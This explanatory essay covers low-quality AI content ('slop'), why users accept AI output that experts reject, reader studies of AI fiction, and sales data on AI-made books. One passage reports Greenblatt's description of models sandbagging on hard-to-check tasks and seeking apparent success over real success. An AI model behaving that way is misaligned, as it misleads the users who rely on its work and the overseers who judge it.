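# Low-effort AI content and the gap between what users accept and what experts would accept

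## What does it mean for AI output to be good enough?

AI slop is a pejorative name for AI-generated content, usually made in bulk, that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning. Many people still read, watch and buy it. Users also sometimes accept more serious output, such as business reports and answers to legal or medical questions, that a specialist would reject.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about $290,000 to produce. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found that it credited a law professor there with a nonexistent book. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. As Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge alerted the press that the report was "full of fabricated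 references". The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that generative AI had helped to produce the report, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

The department may have accepted the report, which a specialist rejected, for any of four reasons. The officials may not have cared about footnotes, may have been unable to tell good ones from bad, or may have thought that checking 237 pages was not worth the effort. Or they may have wanted something from the report that a legal scholar would not look for. The same four explanations are possible whenever people accept AI output that experts would reject. It matters which is true, because a company can profit by making its output look better without improving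 it if users cannot see the faults, whereas users who know about the faults and prefer the savings have not been misled.

### What people mean by slop

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) says that "slop" originally meant soft mud in the 1700s, and that by the 1800s it meant food waste, and then rubbish generally. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces its online use to forums such as 4chan, where from about 2010 people applied it to films and other culture they thought lazily made. By 2022, when several text-to-image models were released to the public, people were also applying it to AI-generated images.

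The term "slop" spread widely in 2024. That May, the X user "deepfates" predicted that it would become the word for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email, and the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea on a widely read blog. Oxford shortlisted "slop" for its 2024 word of the year, and both Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose it as their word of the year for 2025.

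Definitions of slop differ in ways that affect whether anyone can be said to accept it at all. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, reserved the word for material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". On that definition, a video that a viewer went looking for and enjoyed is not slop, however bad it is. Merriam-Webster's definition does not require that the content be unwanted, only that it be low-quality, AI-generated and, usually, produced in quantity. The software entrepreneur Phil Libin, whom Axios quotes in *"AI slop" is in the eye of the beholder*, considers why people use AI. Libin calls it slop when they use AI to make mediocre things with less effort, but not when they use it to make something better than they could have made without it. Li and Banks, who drew their definition from discussions on Reddit,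 include the disagreement in the definition by calling slop "audience-contested" content.

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else, so they describe its typical features. Slop typically looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort than making the same thing without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. The computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro, quoted by Belshaw in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, objects that these features depend on the period. Phones and editing apps also made it easy to produce competent-looking content, and before generative AI, channels were already mass-producing videos in which a mechanical voice read Reddit stories over game footage. Horta Ribeiro suggests that someone who took a current language model back to 2019 could probably win writing prizes with it.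 If he is right, some prose now sounds bad to people because it has become common.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that people use one word for at least six problems. The model may be bad at conceptual work and other tasks whose results are very hard to check, or it may be capable of better work on these tasks but put in little effort. It may "intentionally" (the quotation marks are Greenblatt's) produce poor work that appears good, or it may simply try to make whatever it has produced look good. The other problems are that many people like output with a low-quality feel, so the internet fills up with it, and that AI makes mediocre output so cheap that it floods places that used to get less of it.

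These problems have different remedies. A more capable model would fix a lack of ability, but it wouldn't change the tastes of an audience that enjoys talking cats. The model's own faults may also have separate causes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, describes models as barely trying on writing and conceptual tasks, where no program can score the answer. Greenblatt treats this as related to, but partly distinct from, "apparent-success-seeking", a model's tendency to prioritize appearing to have done a task well over doing it well.

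People who replied to Greenblatt's list added other meanings of "slop". One had heard a researcher at an AI company use it for the verbal tics that help readers recognise AI prose, such as "it's not A, it's B". If a company trained those tics away, its text would be more pleasant to read but no more accurate, and readers would lose one of their cues for when to be careful.

### Apparent and actual quality

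Most of these senses involve a difference between apparent and actual quality. Apparent quality is how good the output seems to the person using it when they judge it. Actual quality is how well the output does its job, once its errors and consequences have come to light. The Deloitte report had high apparent quality for the department in July 2025 and much lower apparent quality after Rudge spoke up, although the original text had not changed.

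Actual quality depends on what the work is for, and people can dispute that too. If the department just needed sound recommendations, the false references did harm only where a recommendation relied on them, which is roughly Deloitte's defence. If the report also had to let outsiders check its reasoning, it failed to do that, whether or not its conclusions were sound.

Expert judgement is evidence of actual quality, but its strength depends on what the expert is judging. When the expert is judging correctness, facts independent of the expert's opinion settle the question. Anyone who doubted Rudge could look up whether the law professor wrote the book. A doctor's verdict on a drug dose is harder for a lay person to confirm, but whether it is right still depends on what the drug does to patients, and other doctors can catch a colleague's mistake.

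No outside standard settles who is right in matters of taste. A bedtime story or a pop song is partly meant to please the person who hears it, so that person's pleasure counts towards its quality, and an expert's dislike does not prove the listener wrong. Experts also agree less with one another about taste. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), professional copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers. They agreed much more about factual problems than about tone or whether a text was slop.

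Critics have also reversed themselves. Kommers and colleagues recall that in 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg called Norman Rockwell's pictures and the songs of Tin Pan Alley kitsch. Rockwell now has a museum, and the songs have become the Great American Songbook. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* adds the example of Grub Street, the London district whose hack writing educated people mocked in the 1700s, while Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. These examples show that an expert's distaste can be a poor predictor of a work's later reputation. They are a weaker defence of slop than they seem, though, because people remember Rockwell and Swift for having lasted, and most of what the critics of their day despised has vanished.

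Experts still know something about taste that newcomers don't. Someone who has read a thousand short stories may notice a formula that a casual reader will tire of only the tenth time they see it. The casual reader's later boredom would be better evidence that the expert was right than the expert's standing is.

### When people stop looking

Few people look for the best available version of anything. They usually settle for one that is good enough, which the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices sets a level of acceptability, considers options as they turn up and takes the first one that reaches it. Simon did not think this foolish, because finding the best option requires information and calculation that people seldom have, and searching takes time and effort. The acceptable level rises when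 good options are easy to find and falls when the search goes badly.

AI output is good enough for a user when it meets the standard at which they stop looking for something better. A chatbot can end the search early even if the user's standards haven't changed, because it supplies an acceptable answer in seconds and the user never sees the better one that a longer search would have found. But users can only judge output by how good it seems, so whether the output they accept is actually good depends on how much of its quality they can see, and when they can see it.

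Economists classify goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which the buyer can judge only by using them. A dress is largely a search good, and a can of tuna is an experience good. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. In their example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

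AI output comes in all these kinds. An image for a party invitation is close to a search good, since the host can see all of it at once. A recipe is an experience good, and users learn that an experience good is faulty only if they blame it for the bad result. In *Baker beware*, Goodman, a CNN reporter and experienced baker, describes following an apparently AI-generated recipe for chocolate acorns that was supposed to take 45 minutes. About five hours later, she had trays of misshapen globs. She first thought she had bought the wrong size of biscuit, and suspected the recipe only after many failed attempts.

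Much legal and medical advice is a credence good. A tenant who follows bad advice and loses a dispute may never know that better advice would have won it. Whether something is a credence good depends on the user as well as the product. Rudge recognized the false book title as soon as he read it, while an official without his background would have needed a reason to check it and then had to look it up. A single document can also combine different kinds of goods. Readers can see its fluency at a glance and discover its usefulness by using it, but they may never learn whether its sources are sound, so their first judgement depends heavily on fluency.

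### Four explanations and how to test them

The four possible reasons for the department's acceptance can now be put more exactly. Suppose a user chooses between an AI version of something and a version that experts consider better. Let *w* be the weight the user gives to quality, *d* the amount by which the better version seems better to the user, and *s* what the AI version saves in money, time and effort. The user takes the AI version when

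*w* × *d* < *s*.

Users who do not care about quality have a *w* close to zero. Users who cannot tell the difference have a *d* close to zero, although the actual difference may be large. Users who judge the saving worth the loss care about quality and see the difference, but for them *s* outweighs the loss. For users whose tastes differ from the experts', *d* is negative because the version that experts prefer seems worse to them.

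A sale or a view shows only that the inequality held. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what people's choices show about what they want, but here the same choice can come from four different states of mind. Telling them apart requires changing the conditions of the choice. Pointing out a flaw raises *d* for a user who had missed it, and training raises *d* more generally. Offering the better version at the same cost sets *s* to zero, and raising the stakes increases *w*.

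| Explanation | Someone points out the flaw | The better version costs the same | The user receives training | The stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users do not care | They carry on | They take either | They see more faults and choose as before | They carry on, unless the consequences make them start to care |
| Users cannot tell | They reject the output or want it corrected | They take either, or whichever looks better | They move to the better version | They seek second opinions but choose no better unaided |
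| The saving is worth the loss | They carry on, having allowed for it | They switch to the better version | They change little | They switch once the likely loss exceeds the saving |
| Users have different tastes | They do not count it as a flaw | They still take the AI version | They can say what experts dislike and still like it | They keep to their preference |

The clearest test of whether users accept AI content because it saves them money or time is to let them choose between an AI version and an alternative that has the same price and takes no longer to get. Matching the price alone isn't enough, because two videos on a free feed have the same price, but one may already be playing while the other takes ten minutes to find. The test also shows whether users are indifferent or like the AI version, because indifferent users will pick more or less at random, while users who like the AI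 version will pick it consistently.

The other tests are easier to get wrong. Telling users that something came from an AI does not point out a flaw. When Goodman asked the food blogger Adam Gallagher about the acorn recipe's website, he answered that it was "almost certainly AI", which doesn't tell us whether the recipe works. A user who rejects a text after learning that an AI wrote it may be objecting to AI, or to having been fooled, without having changed their mind about the writing.

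The effects of training are similarly ambiguous. A fiction course may teach students to notice clichés they had overlooked, which would support the view that they could not recognize them before. It may also change their taste, so that they come to dislike clichés they had noticed and enjoyed. These effects are easier to separate when the fault is factual, such as a false reference, than when it is stylistic.

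Higher stakes affect what a person accepts only if that person bears them. An employee who forwards a weak report may lose nothing if a colleague has to fix it, so the employee's lack of concern is poor evidence of how much the errors matter.

Two of the explanations also overlap. People who cannot tell whether an output is good can often find out by looking up the references, asking a professional or testing the recipe on a small batch, but this takes time, effort or money. A user who skips the check to save these has decided the saving matters more and, as a result, cannot tell. Making the check easier would help show whether the saving was the real reason. If officials could have verified every reference in the Deloitte report with one click and still had not done so, it would be hard to blame the effort of checking.

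## Do general readers and experts judge AI writing differently?

Fiction is a cleaner test of the four explanations than a government report. Readers can read all of a short passage before judging it, and researchers can hide who wrote it. Two passages of the same length take about the same time to read, so someone who picks the AI one isn't doing it to save money or much time.

In two early studies, non-experts preferred AI writing and experts preferred human writing, but the two groups read different texts and might have agreed about the same ones. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts poems by an AI and by famous poets, including Shakespeare. The readers could not reliably tell which were which, and they rated the AI poems more favourably. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty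 of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, describes another 2024 study, in which six literary experts read film synopses by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4. The experts preferred Pron's synopses without knowing which were his.

### The same passages, two kinds of reader

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave general readers and experts the same pairs of texts. The experts were 28 writers, almost all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree from a leading American creative-writing programme. They also wrote the human excerpts, imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description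 of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, and used these to write their own version in up to 450 words. They earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts.

Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, and the researchers paired each human excerpt with one from a model. They then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into short passages. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the human writers had been imitating, and checked that the models were not reproducing text from the books.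 Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

Three of the 28 writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain. None of the judges knew which excerpts came from an AI. For some pairs, they chose the better-written excerpt. For others, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

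Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They divide the odds that a reader chose the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If *p* is the AI's share of the choices, the first odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the second are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing them gives

OR = (*p*/(1 − *p*))², and therefore *p* = √OR/(1 + √OR).

A ratio of 1 means an even split. For writing quality after fine-tuning, the general readers' ratio was 5.42. The square root of 5.42 is 2.33, so about 2.33 general readers chose the AI excerpt for every one who chose the human excerpt. The AI's share was therefore 2.33/3.33, or 70%. The same formula turns all the ratios into shares.

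| | Experts' odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers' odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompting, closeness to style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, closeness to style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The four fine-tuning shares match the win rates reported by Chakrabarty and colleagues. For prompted text, they report that general readers chose the AI excerpt on quality in 50% to 62% of cases, depending on the model, a range that includes 57%. They also report that experts had a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted text. That figure is an odds ratio, and the experts actually chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

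The two groups disagreed about the same texts. They were about 30 percentage points apart on the quality of prompted AI writing, which one group preferred and the other did not. Fine-tuning led both groups to prefer the AI's writing and cut the gap to about 12 points. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned text was slight, at 58%, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

These results are about short imitations. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot, and the human writers were writing in someone else's voice. The experts, aged 25 to 35, were at the start of their careers, though several have since won major fellowships or book contracts. The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human excerpts.

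### Agreement among readers

The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers.

A kappa of 0.08 could mean that general readers had real preferences that differed from person to person, which is how Chakrabarty and colleagues interpret it, or that many of them were close to guessing. If everyone had guessed, the AI would have won about half the time rather than 57%. But it would win 57% of the time if 86% of readers guessed and the other 14% always chose the AI text. Showing people the same pairs again some weeks later would help to separate the two explanations, because people with settled tastes would repeat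 their choices more often than guessers.

The experts' agreement about quality rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning. Their votes were now split almost evenly overall, but they mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which it had lost. General readers' agreement rose only slightly, to 0.12.

### Clichés and the marks of AI prose

Fine-tuning may have changed the experts' minds by making the AI text harder to detect. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. When the AI text came from prompting, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with higher Pangram scores. General readers did not penalise detectable text, either before or after fine-tuning.

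That association is less informative than it seems, because the detector flagged nearly all the AI texts and none of the human ones. Its score is therefore almost a label for who wrote what, and the experts' preference for human writing is already known. The researchers learned more by testing which features of the prose explained the experts' penalty. They estimated that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, that share fell to 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

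Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the reversal by removing the quirks of AI prose. Clichés probably contributed, but they explain only about a sixth of the penalty, and the three stylistic features the researchers tested together explain only about a quarter. The rest of what experts disliked in prompted text is still unidentified. It may be something hard to count, such as a narrator with no particular way of seeing things.

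### What each group rewards

The judges also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed these explanations from the same 28 experts and 131 general readers. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually said that a passage was moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the general readers' 79, and said more about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed.

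Sometimes both groups noticed the same feature and valued it differently. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences, asked "Why are the sentences so unbearably long". In another pair, an expert admired the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" of an excerpt that a general reader found "hard to grasp at first" and had to reread. In other cases they agreed. A fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson included a sentence about how the sight of a wild berry warns against picking it. A general reader and an expert both chose that excerpt. The general reader thought the image was beautiful, and the expert praised the rhythm.

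Chakrabarty and Dhillon put the gap between experts and general readers at 38.7 percentage points for prompted text and 6.7 points after fine-tuning. These figures cannot be compared directly with the shares in the table, because they count the majority verdict of three experts or five general readers on each pair. Majority voting tends to widen a margin. For example, if three judges each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, at least two of them will choose it about 82% of the time. After fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The larger analysis, which counted every individual judgement by 516 general readers, did find a significant difference. It is the better guide here, because a small difference is easy to miss among 90 verdicts from each group.

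Marco and colleagues looked for the same division in five older collections totalling 1,471 stories, rated by 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how closely adjacent sentences were linked and how much the mood changed. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts the reader would rate higher, then checked which features most influenced its predictions. Readers fell into two groups. "Surface-focused" readers, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language, while "holistic" readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and the emotional course of the story.

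This fits the explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but unlike in their study, the experts and non-experts in Marco and colleagues' data had mostly rated different texts. For example, seven critics and writers compared AI stories with ones from *The New Yorker*, while business students rated synopses by a small AI model and by average writers. Some of the difference between the two profiles may therefore come from the texts, since readers can't reward thematic development in a synopsis that has none.

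Marco and colleagues assume that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, and they treat disagreement as real variation in taste, but their method can't test that assumption. If a model shows no effect of thematic development on someone's ratings, the reader may have noticed the themes and not cared, or may have missed them. The distinction matters beyond literature because developers also train models on the judgements of raters who may be missing things.

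### Newer models and newer readers

All three models in the 2025 study date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Most later tests have asked only general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. That is close to their own 57%, although the quiz takers were self-selected. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had earlier run a similar quiz on his blog, with eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test*, his readers could not reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and preferred the AI stories. Many of them presumably read a lot of fantasy, so familiarity with a genre may not be enough to make readers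 judge as the experts did.

*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, reports a more careful experiment, with 1,682 participants in the published version. Each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told some readers the truth about who had written the story and misled others. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. With only three stories on each side, a single strong or weak story could have shifted the averages considerably.

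Sears and Weisberg then gave 905 other people two stories on the same theme, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. In one experiment 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would produce. In the other only 39% did. Since that is worse than guessing, readers must have noticed a real difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by assuming that the story they liked better was the human one.

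People who said they knew a lot about AI did better at this task, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This suggests that people need practice with AI prose to recognise it. Literary knowledge could still be useful for judging quality, because identifying an author and judging a story are different skills, and the participants rated their own expertise.

None of these newer tests compares how trained and untrained readers judge the output of a 2026 model, and the January 2026 companion study used the same 28 experts and 2024 models as the original. It is therefore unclear whether experts would still reject prompted text three times out of four. Fine-tuning a 2024 model changed their verdict, so a newer model might do the same with instructions alone. But developers may also have trained newer models towards the clear, agreeable prose that general readers already liked.

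### What an AI label changes

People rate the same text lower when researchers tell them that an AI wrote it, an effect that blind tests don't measure. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an early experiment in which this happened whether a person or ChatGPT had actually written the story. A later project ran sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers who believed an AI was the author gave lower ratings even when the researchers varied the form, the narrator, the emotional tone and whether the characters were humans, animals or robots. The researchers also tried to reduce the effect, which the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* calls persistent and hard to shift.

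Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can affect their ratings less than the writing itself does. In *Bot or not*, believing that a person had written a story raised its ratings by about 3%, which is less than the AI stories' lead over human stories in quality or engagement. AI stories that readers believed were human-written got the highest ratings.

Il Foglio concludes that the belief in human authorship is an "aesthetic prejudice", but ratings alone can't distinguish prejudice from two other possible motives. Readers may reasonably care where a story came from, just as someone may value a letter from a friend more than an identical one from a stranger. General readers who suspect that they miss faults in AI prose may also treat the label as a clue to quality, which gives them a reason to mark a story down even if they have found nothing wrong with it.

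Lower ratings do not always change people's behavior. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the opening of a short story, told them that either a human or an AI had written it, and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but not the time and money they were willing to spend. The evidence from real markets is less clear-cut. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which titles with signs of AI sold fewer copies.

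Labels can sway experts too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study after telling them that they had sometimes preferred the AI's writing. One was "pretty horrified". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so chosen the easier text over the more original one. This writer may really have judged carelessly, or may, despite being a trained reader, have been swayed by the label, since they found a flaw in their judgement only after learning that it had favoured the AI.

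### Ignorance or taste?

General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, modestly when the AI worked from instructions and strongly after fine-tuning. If they had seen no difference, they would have split evenly. Some also noticed qualities that experts admire, such as a difficult voice or a long sentence, and disliked them. These readers thought the AI text was better, not merely acceptable, so *d* in the earlier inequality, the amount by which the expert-approved version seems better to the user, was negative for them.

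The experts' agreement is weaker evidence for their verdicts than it looks. All 28 studied in the United States, most of them in similar programmes, and teachers in such programmes have changed their minds about what good writing is. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's observation that "Show, don't tell", the slogan of the 1940s, gave way to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Readers trained on the earlier slogan might agree with one another just as much but reach different verdicts. Still, shared training does not make a judgement arbitrary, and it may help people notice qualities that are really in the writing.

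Another complication is that an easier text saves readers effort, even when it is no shorter. The general readers earned about $15 an hour on an online platform, and the experts earned $7.50 for each quality judgement. A participant working through a batch of unfamiliar literary excerpts has some reason to favour the one that doesn't need rereading. The same person reading a novel in bed might be more patient, or even less willing to make an effort.

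The results after fine-tuning suggest that general readers and experts share some of their tastes, but that experts are more sensitive to some faults. Fine-tuning removed features of prompted AI text that experts disliked, and the AI's share of general readers' votes rose from 57% to 70%. If general readers had liked the prompted text for those features, its share should have fallen. Fine-tuning on only 30 authors could have skewed that comparison, but with both groups of readers pooled, the AI's share on quality rose for 24 of those 30. General readers seem to have tolerated or overlooked the clichés in the prompted text while enjoying its clarity. Like the experts, they liked the AI's prose more without the clichés.

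Whether overlooking a cliché is a mistake depends on how much someone reads, because a single 450-word excerpt does not show that a phrase is common in other texts. A reader who enjoys the phrase the first time has not misjudged the passage, but may tire of it after enough repetitions, as a casual reader of formulaic stories may.

An experiment could test this by having general readers read ten or twenty stories from the same model, then choose again between AI and human excerpts. It could also point out the recurring phrases to half of them. If the preference for AI writing persisted in both groups, it would be hard to attribute it to ignorance. If it faded, the experts' judgment would have predicted what general readers think after reading more AI writing. The experiments so far have recorded first impressions, which also matter when a reader judges a book by its opening page.

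## Do people choose AI-made work when they are paying for it?

Most readers in these experiments did not have to buy the text they preferred. Sales figures show what people do with their own money, and several sets of figures now list AI-made products separately. The easiest way to compare them is to divide AI's share of demand by its share of supply. A ratio of 1 means that the average AI product does as well as the average product of any kind.

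*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches the full text of 14,419 self-published books to their daily sales on Amazon. All were genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers. *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (CGTrader, 2026) covers a year of trade on a website where designers sell digital 3D models for games, films, architecture and 3D printing. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives figures from Deezer, a Paris-based music streaming service that runs an AI detector on its uploads.

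| Market | AI's share of supply | AI's share of demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published genre fiction on Amazon | 20.0% of titles | 11.3% of revenue | 0.57 |
| 3D models on CGTrader | 17.6% of uploads | 1.1% of revenue | 0.06 |
| Music on Deezer | about 50% of uploads | 1–3% of streams | 0.02–0.06 |

In all three markets, AI's share of demand is well below its share of supply, but this doesn't show that buyers looked at AI work and turned it down. That conclusion would require AI and human products that had been on sale for the same time, came from equally well-known people and were equally easy to find. Buyers would also have to know, or be able to see, which was which. Each market fails at least one of these conditions.

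The ratio also doesn't measure scale. It would fall if someone uploaded a million more AI books that nobody opened, even though no reader had changed their mind. With a ratio of 0.57, AI books still took about a ninth of the revenue.

### Who writes the AI books

Many AI books sell badly largely because of who writes them. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied ebooks of every kind on Amazon. Monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. According to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, releases rose from roughly 100,000 books a month to over 300,000.

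In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a May 2026 version of their paper, the two economists ran 1,000-word previews of about 38,000 books released from 2023 to 2025 through Pangram, the AI detector used in the fine-tuning experiment. They could not see sales, so they counted how many people had rated each book and adjusted for how long it had been out. Among books from the same category and month, those with AI text had 61% fewer ratings. Buyers of AI books might be less inclined to leave a rating, so the researchers also checked Amazon's sales ranks and found that AI books did worse there too.

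Reimers and Waldfogel then followed individual authors in eight smaller categories, such as world history and mysteries with women detectives. In 2025, AI books in these categories had 78% fewer ratings than other books. When they compared only books by the same author, the gap was 29%. Authors who had published nothing before 2023 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, those whose earlier books had done poorly used AI more.

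So most people who passed over an AI book by an unknown author would probably have passed over that author's unaided work too. The remaining 29% may be because readers like the AI text less, but authors may also use AI for the books they care about and promote least. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that better technology is shrinking the same-author gap, which was 35% in 2023, but the change is well within the margin of error.

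Something similar may be happening with smartphone apps. Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis found that app launches surged after AI coding agents arrived, while fewer apps attracted more than ten reviews (described in Rogelberg 2026, *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*). One of Zhang's explanations is that the agents let inexperienced people publish apps, whose apps are worse because they know less about design.

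### What the extra books are worth

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books benefit readers. They used consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay for it. In their model, surplus is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(*δ*/(1 − *σ*)))^(1 − *σ*)],

where the sum runs over all the books on offer. Each book's *δ* is its appeal, inferred from how many people use it, and *σ* measures how readily readers swap one book for another. The researchers calculated the surplus from all of a year's new books, then removed the AI books and calculated it again.

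By this method, AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Other values of *σ* put the 2025 figure between 3.2% and 9.8%. AI more than doubled the number of new books that year, so the average AI book added very little. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the gain as "only" modest in the latest version of their paper. They had given a much higher estimate in January 2026, when they inferred AI's effect from the growth in releases and thought it could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half.

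Even the lower estimate may be too favourable. The model adds a positive amount for every book, so it cannot show a loss, however many bad books a reader has to search through to find a good one. It also infers a book's appeal from use, so a book that someone bought, hated and rated at one star counts as much as one they loved. AI books were rated about 0.2 stars lower within the same category and month, which suggests that their buyers were disappointed somewhat more often. The May version defined "quality" as whatever induces people to buy a book, which is close to apparent quality. The latest version replaces "Quality" in the title with "Usage".

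### The AI novels that sell

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues had better data on a narrower market. They obtained whole books rather than previews, and a major publisher gave them its estimates of daily sales. They also used Pangram, and counted a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages. This was true of 20% of their titles, far fewer than the majority that Reimers and Waldfogel found for 2025. The share may be lower because fiction contains less AI text than categories such as travel and computing, and because the sample goes back to 2023. The sample also leaves out titles that hardly ever sold, which probably makes books with AI text appear to sell better than they do.

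In the first 90 days after release, including any pre-orders, the average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. The gap widens with a higher threshold for AI text. Books with more than 50% AI text made up 15.0% of titles but earned 7.1% of revenue, a ratio of 0.47. Books with some AI text, but no more than 25%, earned a share of revenue almost equal to their share of titles.

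Readers do not seem to buy AI books mainly for their low price. Of all sales, 12.1% were of books with substantial AI text, and these brought in 11.3% of the revenue. The corresponding figures for books without any were 71.7% and 72.5%. The average copy sold therefore cost only about 8% less in the first group than in the second. The most successful AI book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, or about $8 a copy, and each of the top 15 earned at least $220,000 in its first year.

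Buyers mostly had no way of knowing that they were choosing AI. None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text to the company, but Reimers and Waldfogel note that it does not tell shoppers. The market therefore resembles a blind test, except that shoppers also see the cover, the description and other readers' reviews. Their purchases show that AI novels can satisfy demand for fiction, but not that people would buy them if they knew AI had generated the text.

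By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of sales in the sample, up from almost nothing in early 2023. They also made up 31% of the new arrivals in each genre's top 25. But Chakrabarty and colleagues built these rankings from their own sample, which consists almost entirely of self-published books released since January 2023. AI books would probably make up a smaller share of Amazon's actual bestseller lists, which include older books and those from traditional publishers.

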